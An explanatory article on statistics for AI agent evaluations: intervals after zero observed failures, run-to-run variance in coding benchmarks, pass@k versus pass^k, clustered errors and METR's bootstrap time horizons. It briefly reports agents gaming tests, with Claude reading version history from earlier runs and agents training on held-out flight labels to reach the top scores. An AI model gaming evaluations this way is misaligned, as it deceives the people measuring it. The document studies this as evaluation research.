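# Confidence intervals, distributions and zero observed failures in AI agent evaluations

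## What repeated runs of an agent can estimate

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a booking system, over many steps to complete a task. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Some tests measure capability, such as the share of software bugs an agent repairs, while others look for an event that should not happen, such as an agent deleting a customer's data. The same agent can attempt the same task twice and succeed only once, so its score is an estimate of an underlying rate and carries an error. This error is easiest to overlook when testers see no failures. An agent that fails one run in ten would still complete twenty runs without a failure about 12% of the time.

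A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to scored outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A task is one test problem or scenario, which testers may run many times. A failure is the event that a safety test counts, and testers have to define it before they begin. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the event counted is the agent's success, such as a completed break-in, but the arithmetic is the same. The failure rate is the unknown probability that a run under stated conditions fails.

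### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes by choosing each small piece of text at random from candidates with different probabilities. Two runs can therefore diverge in the first sentence, and every later step depends on the earlier ones. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores still varied between runs at temperature zero. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the hardware, the agent's environment and the evaluation procedure as further sources of variation.

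An agent's success rate can depend a good deal on the environment it runs in. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six allowances of computing resources. The Claude model, the tasks and the harness (the software that passes the model's requests to its tools) stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under strict limits. This was partly because 5.8% of runs failed for infrastructure reasons under strict limits, against 0.5% with no limits. But above roughly three times the recommended resources, success rose faster than these failures fell, because the agent could install large software packages and run tests that needed more memory than the tighter limits allowed. The resource limit therefore partly determines which ability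 the test measures, and a success rate is hard to interpret if the limit isn't published with it.

Graders also add variation. Many evaluations use a second language model to judge the agent's work, and that model may reach different verdicts on the same work. A grader can also make the same mistake every time, which repeated runs with that grader would not expose. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score was 95% after staff fixed the grading and the task descriptions and gave the agent a less restrictive harness.

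A count such as "3 failures in 200" means little until the testers say what they counted. They have to decide in advance how to classify awkward cases. For example, an agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the conversation would pass it. Testers have to define the denominator just as carefully. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the set, which is larger than many of the score differences between models on leaderboards.

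### These tasks, or tasks like them

Suppose testers run an agent many times on each of 20 tasks, and it passes 14 of them every time and fails the other 6 every time. Its success rate on these 20 tasks is 70%, with practically no uncertainty. If the tasks are a sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, 70% is only an estimate of the agent's success rate on that collection, and the usual 95% margin (explained below) is about 20 points either way.

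NIST's 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. They need different error calculations. The common method divides the standard deviation of scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. The same data can therefore show a significant difference between two models on the benchmark without establishing which would do better on new questions.

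Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) splits a model's score on one question into the average it would reach over endless attempts and a random component specific to that attempt. More runs of the same question shrink the random component, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

Most safety claims cover more than the testers' scenarios, because users will create others. So 300 clean runs of one scenario are very different evidence from one clean run of each of 300 scenarios, even though both are recorded as "0 of 300". Repeated runs of one scenario tend to agree, so statisticians treat them as a cluster rather than as independent draws. The formulas below assume independent draws.

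### The binomial model and its error

In the simplest model of a test, each of n runs fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, as if each run were a toss of an unfair coin. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail.

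Both assumptions take work to satisfy. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, defines its pass rate for one agent, one scenario and one evaluator, because changing any of them can change the rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for certifying control policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode so that nothing carries over. Carry-over is a practical problem with language agents. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Leftover files or a shared memory limit can also make several runs fail together, and testers learn much less from ten failures with one cause than from ten independent ones.

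If the model holds, the observed rate p̂ (failures divided by runs) estimates p. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions of the test, is √(p̂(1−p̂)/n). The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, but charts of AI results often show only one standard error on each side. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that these shorter bars capture the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to assume they are nearly certain to contain it.

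The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true rate or does not. If many teams repeated the study with fresh runs and each computed its own interval, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook interval relies on the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results approach. This approximation is poor when there are few runs and the failure rate is near zero. One failure in 20 runs gives an estimate of 5% and a standard error of 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures in 20 runs, p̂ is 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the runs had proved that the agent never fails. Two runs without a failure would give the same interval.

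This collapse is an extreme case of a more general weakness in the normal interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true accuracy values at random between 0 and 1 and simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve.) They then measured each type of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval was only 92.5%. The bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many resamples of the data, also fell short. With zero failures, it gives an interval of zero width, because every resample is also all zeros. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already called the normal interval's coverage chaotic and the common textbook advice on when to trust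 it misleading.

Two older intervals fix this problem. The Wilson interval, from 1927, computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate p̂. It includes every p for which p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of p, or |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n). Setting the two sides equal and squaring gives a quadratic equation whose solutions are the ends of the interval. For 0 failures in 20 runs, the interval extends from 0% to 16.1%.

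The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. If k failures are observed, its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5% for a two-sided 95% interval, or 5% for a one-sided 95% upper bound. With one failure in 20 runs, the one-sided bound is 21.6%. The method guarantees at least the stated coverage for every sample size and every true rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof for the one-sided case. The true rate can exceed the bound only when the observed count is improbably low for that rate, and such counts occur at most 5% of the time.

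The guarantee makes Clopper–Pearson intervals wider. Bowyer and colleagues find them too conservative for ordinary benchmark scores and prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for small samples. But Clopper–Pearson seems the right choice for an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. The one-sided 95% Wilson limit for 0 failures in 20 runs is 11.9%. An agent that fails 11.9% of the time would pass all 20 runs in 7.9% of tests, so the limit's error probability is above the nominal 5%.

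### The bound after zero failures

With no failures the Clopper–Pearson bound reduces to a formula that anyone can derive. One run passes with probability 1−p. If the runs are independent, all n pass with probability (1−p)^n. The larger p is, the smaller this probability becomes, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it has dropped to 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking the n-th root of both sides gives 1−p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

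p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is about 3/n when n is large. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), and 1 − e^(−x) is very close to x for small x. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and medical researchers popularized it as a way to interpret drug trials in which no side effects were observed.

| Runs, all without failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
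|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shortcut gives a more cautious (higher) bound than the exact calculation when n is small, and the two nearly match from about 100 runs. The table also shows that lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs without a failure. For an agent that works for hours on each task, 3,000 runs may be impractical.

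Published upper limits for the same data can differ because some are one-sided and others are two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit solves (1−p)^n = 0.025. For 0 failures in 20 runs, that gives 16.8% instead of the one-sided 13.9%, and the shortcut becomes roughly 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Both limits are valid. The formulas and the software example in Bowyer and colleagues are two-sided, which makes sense for a benchmark score that could be off in either direction. In a safety test, usually only a higher failure rate is a concern. If a report gives a "95% upper limit" without saying which kind it is, readers can't tell how it was calculated, and a developer could make the same result look better by switching from two-sided to one-sided. From here on, "upper bound" without further label means the one-sided 95% limit.

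### What the bound does not mean

After 20 clean runs, failure rates above the bound of 13.9% are implausible, because an agent that failed 13.9% of the time would produce 20 clean runs only 5% of the time. Many lower rates fit the record better. An agent with a failure rate of 5% would produce 20 clean runs 36% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would do so 82% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to plan around 13.9% as the expected failure rate, or to report the rate as zero.

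The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound, not the probability that the agent is safe. A failure rate below 13.9% may be far from safe if a failure wipes a database. People who want a probability statement about the rate itself need a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before testing. If every rate from 0% to 100% was considered equally plausible beforehand, 20 runs without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%. This bound is close to 13.9%, but it depends on the prior, and an evaluator who was more suspicious of the agent before testing would get a higher one.

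Zero observed failures can also result from a faulty test. Anthropic advises that when a capable model never solves a task over many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. Developers who want high scores have a strong reason to look for that fault. They lack this incentive when zero is the result everyone hoped for, so someone has to check the test deliberately.

### From one run to many uses

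A failure rate per run can look small and still add up. If each use of the agent fails with probability p, independently of the rest, then m uses all go well with probability (1−p)^m, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)^m.

When an agent passes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. If the true rate were that high, a customer who used the agent 100 times would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Over 300 uses the chance would be 95%, because the bound is defined as the rate at which 300 runs would include a failure 95% of the time. Passing every test run therefore gives little assurance that the agent will get through the same number of uses without a failure, and agents in commercial service can reach that number within minutes.

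Here too the formula needs independent uses and a rate that stays the same after release. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines both conditions for dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in several steps, or milestones. It starts from four milestones, each tested ten times without a success, and calculates how many further attempts the agent can make while the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is 169 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

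Dependence between attempts can cause larger errors. In an example from the same paper, a hidden condition stays fixed for the whole series of attempts and determines whether they all succeed or all fail. If the condition allows success in 10% of cases, tests of either milestone from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would suggest a 1% chance of reaching both milestones in two attempts. The real chance is 10%, because whenever the first attempt succeeds, the second does too. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require that the success rates measured in testing remain an upper limit on the success rates in deployment at every point, whatever has happened before. They call this the transport assumption and state that the test runs do not check it.

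## How much a coding agent's average score changes between runs

Automated tests can score a coding agent's work, so researchers can repeat the same tasks thousands of times and measure how much the results vary. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues reported 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to resolve 500 issues from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model worked in two harnesses ("scaffolds" in the paper) and at two temperatures, zero and the model's usual setting. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

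A round is one run of every task, and most published scores come from a single round. Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten rounds scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B, in a harness called R2E-Gym, scored 21.4% in its worst round and 26.4% in its best. Developers who had changed the agent's instructions between those two rounds could easily have credited the change with a five-point improvement.

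The gap between best and worst grows with the number of rounds, so the standard deviation between rounds is a better summary. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce it in any of the six pairings of model and harness, and it rose in four of them.

### How two runs of one task diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median was token 5 at the usual temperature, about 0.5% of the way through the run, and token 56 at temperature zero. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, because small rounding errors can change which token that is. These errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

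One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a standard method to a class called Paginator, and two of its runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for the class and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and later inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. This hand-picked case shows how a small difference can decide the outcome, but not how often that happens. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more, because a difference has more text to spread through, but they did not test this.

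### How many rounds a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For two agents whose scores both have standard deviation σ between rounds, the number of rounds each agent needs to reveal a true difference of Δ is

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ/Δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 rounds per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 rounds, or 18,000 runs per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds. The number also grows with σ, so the most stable configuration would need 8 rounds to detect a 1-point difference and the least stable would need 51.

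This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve from round to round. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a test of this assumption, although ten rounds are too few to reliably detect a modest departure from it.

Here σ measures only how much the score varies between runs on the same 500 tasks, so nine rounds can show that one agent is better at these tasks, but not that it would be better at others.

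### Between-task and within-task variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how the choice of tasks and the randomness of each run combine in the error of an average score. For N tasks with K runs each, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

between-task variance/N + within-task variance/(NK).

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between tasks. The within-task variance is the average of p(1−p) over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. It is zero when the agent always gets the same result on each task, and largest when the agent solves every task half the time.

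For example, an agent that averages 50% on 500 tasks might have a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, which must add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With one run per task, the variance of its average score is 0.15/500 + 0.10/500 = 0.0005, so the standard error is 2.24 percentage points. Ten runs per task would divide only the second term by ten.

| Runs per task (K) | Standard error for tasks like these | Standard error for these 500 tasks |
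|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 points | 1.41 points |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.73 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the between-task term because the choice of tasks adds no error when the claim covers only those tasks. Its first entry, 1.41 points, is close to the median of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between rounds, so 0.10 is a realistic within-task variance for agents of this type.

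The standard error in the middle column can't fall below 1.73 points, however many times each task is run. With 5,000 runs in total, the standard error is 1.79 points for 500 tasks run ten times each and 0.71 points for 5,000 tasks run once each. But good tasks are expensive to write, and repeated runs can show how consistently an agent solves the same task, as the comparison of pass@k and pass^k below illustrates. Single runs can't show this.

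Repeating runs reduces variance more when results vary more between runs of the same task, relative to the differences between tasks. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Four runs per task then halve the total variance, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, because doing so can increase the variance between tasks, which more runs can't reduce. Suppose a model answers two true-or-false questions, and at its normal temperature it gets one right 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. At temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness within each question but makes the success rates differ more between questions. If success rates are spread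 evenly from 0 to 1, the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a test at temperature zero would have underestimated its performance in normal use.

### Clustered errors and paired comparisons

An analyst with 5,000 results from 500 tasks may be tempted to treat them as 5,000 independent results. The standard error would then seem to be √(0.25/5,000), or 0.71 points, when for tasks like these it is really 1.79. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

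1 + (m−1)ρ,

where m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. For repeated runs of one task, ρ is the between-task share of the total variance, here 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Ten runs per task give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 5,000 runs therefore tell us as much about similar tasks as 781 runs of 781 different tasks would, and √(0.25/781) is again 1.79 points.

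Tasks can form clusters as well. The reading test DROP asks several questions about each passage, and the mathematics test MGSM repeats every question in several languages. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

(1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. If scores on questions about the same passage tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM, but only 1.10 times on another reading test, RACE-H, so the size of the correction is hard to guess. SWE-bench tasks from the same software project may also form clusters, in which case even 1.79 points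 would be too small.

Analysts still seem to underestimate standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors for this reason. People who prefer the bootstrap can get the same protection by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

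Pairing works in the opposite direction and makes comparisons more precise. If two agents attempt the same tasks, both will tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. An analyst who subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task removes much of that shared variation. The standard error of the average difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. Suppose each agent has a standard error of 1.79 points and r is 0.75. The difference then has a standard error of 1.26 points, against 2.53 if the analyst ignores the pairing. For an observed lead of 3 points, the paired 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points and excludes zero, while the unpaired one runs from −2.0 to 8.0.

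Miller illustrates the effect on a decision with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. After pairing and clustering, only Galleon's 2.5-point lead on one benchmark differs clearly from zero, although Dreadnought's leads of about 3 points on the other two make it look like the better choice. Galleon's lead is clearer because it comes from a benchmark with 5,000 questions. One of Dreadnought's leads rests on 164 questions.

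His sample-size formula accounts for the choice of questions, which the formula for rounds leaves out. Under plausible assumptions (evenly spread success rates, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no randomness within questions), detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. With 500 questions, the smallest difference the test can detect with the same power is 4.2 points. Two versions of one agent are probably much more strongly correlated, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the smallest detectable difference to 1.6 points. Still, a 2-point gain that is clear on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after nine rounds may not be enough evidence of a gain on other tasks.

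### Agents with the same average

Two agents can both average 50% on 500 tasks when one solves the same 250 tasks every time and the other solves each task half the time. A user would have very different experiences with them. The difference shows up in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
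|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 93.75% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6.25% |
| Standard deviation between rounds | 0 | 2.24 points |

For the agent on the right, pass^4 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 6.25% = 93.75%. If a programmer can run the agent four times and recognise a correct solution, pass@4 is the relevant measure, and the agent on the right is much more useful. Pass^4 is more relevant if the agent handles the same type of request every day without anyone checking.

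Analysts have to compute pass^k and pass@k for each task and then average over the tasks. If a task has c successes in m runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k). Raising the overall average to the power k gives a badly wrong answer unless all tasks are equally hard. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, and 0.344⁵ is 0.5%. Its measured pass^5 was 15.5% because it solved some tasks nearly every time.

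Its pass@5 was 52.9%. Subtracting its pass^5 gives the share of tasks on which the agent would be expected to succeed in some of five runs and fail in others, which was 37.4%. For Devstral-2 in the simpler harness, which averaged 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so this share was 27.1%.

Individual results can vary even more while the overall score stays steady. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 16 everyday programming scenarios. An agent works through each scenario once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, which makes 32 test points. They ran the whole set five times with one mid-range model, GLM-5.1. The overall quality index, which averages automated checks and a language-model judge's ratings, had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on the automated checks, the agent passed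 15 points all five times, failed one all five times, and had mixed results on the other 16.

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The average pass rate in these figures is 72.5%, while pass^5 is 47% and pass@5 is 97%. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in the quality index to the automated checks and describe the unstable points as a small set, but half of the test points are unstable, which doesn't seem small. The index is steady partly because the automated checks make up only one sixth of it and partly because lucky and unlucky results cancel out over 32 points. A developer who looked only at the index would conclude that this agent behaves much the same every time.

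### Many runs of a single task

A company that gives an agent a single job can't rely on luck averaging out over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeatedly gave agents the same machine-learning job, which was to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored the result on a million flights withheld from the agents, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

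In their main experiment, the researchers paired three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. Scoring error was about 0.0005, too small to explain this variation. When the researchers compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. A team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing to tell reliably which is better.

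Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 times the standard error of that difference. But the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, so a team that tried each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for example by training on labelled flights meant only for checking the agent's work. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but left the spread between pairing averages almost unchanged. Keeping only the highest-scoring result would therefore have favoured runs that broke the rules. At a rate of 10 in 312, a team that ran an agent three times would have only about a 9% chance of seeing a violation.

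Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka conclude that a few attempts are enough to get a good program, but finding out which agent is better takes dozens. With rule-breaking runs rejected, the best of three attempts typically beat a single attempt by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gain from using the larger model. These results come from one task, and the gains were partly specific to the year of data the agents had worked with. The programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year.

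### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat variation between runs as one part of a broader problem. The group, from Princeton University, surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and derived four dimensions of reliability with twelve measures between them:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
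- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including booking changes and refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each request and, in separate tests, made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

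Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and on GAIA barely at all. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well but did worse when tasks were reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA most of them became worse at telling which of their answers were right.

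For each task, the consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This score is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. An agent that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent. With only five runs, the score also tends to be too high for erratic agents. One that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, when its true value is 0. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so their results may not match the consistency that users see at normal settings.

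Their treatment of safety separates the frequency of violations from their severity. A language model checks each run for broken rules and rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). The safety score is then

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

An agent that commits a minor violation on 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as an agent that does something severe, such as deleting a customer's records, on 2.5% of tasks. Their owners would not consider them equally safe, so the researchers report the frequency and severity of violations alongside the product of the two. They also leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would otherwise score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also says that most agent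 failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

In the Princeton tests, newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. But 26 tasks are too few to estimate how rare, so the study is better evidence about common violations than about severe ones. If an agent had no severe violations on any of the 26 tasks, the upper bound on its chance of committing one within five runs of a similar new task would be 10.9%.

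How much unreliability is acceptable depends on whether people check the agent's work. Princeton University's summary of the study suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output people review. The summary describes 90% success with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

### What a results table should show

A single percentage leaves out most of what these studies found. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the standard error under each score, and paired differences between models. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k next to the average, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend reporting rule-breaking alongside quality. A table that combines these suggestions is only a few lines longer than a single percentage. The agent in this example is fictional.

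| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 500 tasks, 5 runs each |
| Average score, with 95% interval for similar tasks | 50.0% (46.4% to 53.6%) |
| Standard deviation between rounds | 1.4 points |
| Tasks solved in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 runs | 148, 57, 45, 45, 57, 148 |
| pass@5 and pass^5 | 70.4% and 29.6% |
| Change from the previous version on the same tasks, with 95% interval | +2.0 points (−0.8 to +4.8) |
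| Minor violations | 40 runs, on 12 tasks |
| Severe violations | 0 runs; upper bound 0.6% |

The row that counts tasks by number of successes is probably the most useful addition, since readers can calculate the average, pass@k and pass^k from it. Testers should also list which tasks are in each group, so that developers can look at the unstable ones. The exact model version, harness, temperature, resource limits and dates belong below the table, because a change in any of them can move the score outside the interval.

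The example's bound for severe violations is calculated from the 500 tasks, not the 2,500 runs. It limits the chance that a new task from the same source leads to a severe violation in at least one of five runs, and the average rate per run can't be higher than that. Using 2,500 would give a bound of 0.12%, which holds only if repeated runs of a task are independent. We can't check this from the results when no run has a severe violation, because every run has the same outcome.

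## Bootstrap intervals in METR's measurements of task length

A benchmark score is an average, so a short formula gives its standard error. For results of longer calculations that have no such formula, analysts often use the bootstrap. A prominent example is the time horizon that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures for new AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The estimates are 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

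A horizon of 110 minutes doesn't mean the model can work alone for 110 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors corrected this misreading and wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

### From runs to a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to agents. The original suite had 170 tasks, which ranged from choosing the right file name in a few seconds to completing software projects over many hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time taken by the people who succeeded. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes.

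Every run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so nine versions of one puzzle count as three tasks.

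Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. The model then solves half of the two-hour tasks, 23% of the eight-hour tasks and 80% of the 24-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter.

### How METR resamples its data

If METR had written different tasks, it would have measured a different horizon. The bootstrap estimates how different by treating the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written. Kwa and colleagues resample at three levels and then refit the curve:

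1. They draw task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have as many as in the original data. With 79 families, some come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Within each family drawn, they draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, they draw from the model's runs in the same way.
4. They fit the logistic curve to the resampled data and record the new time horizon.

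They repeat this 10,000 times. Sorting the 10,000 horizons and cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% leaves the 95% interval.

The intervals for different models are not independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. They estimate that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Because the tasks are shared, two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly. To compare them, an analyst should divide one horizon by the other within each resample and take the percentiles of that ratio. This method has the same advantage as the paired comparisons of coding agents above.

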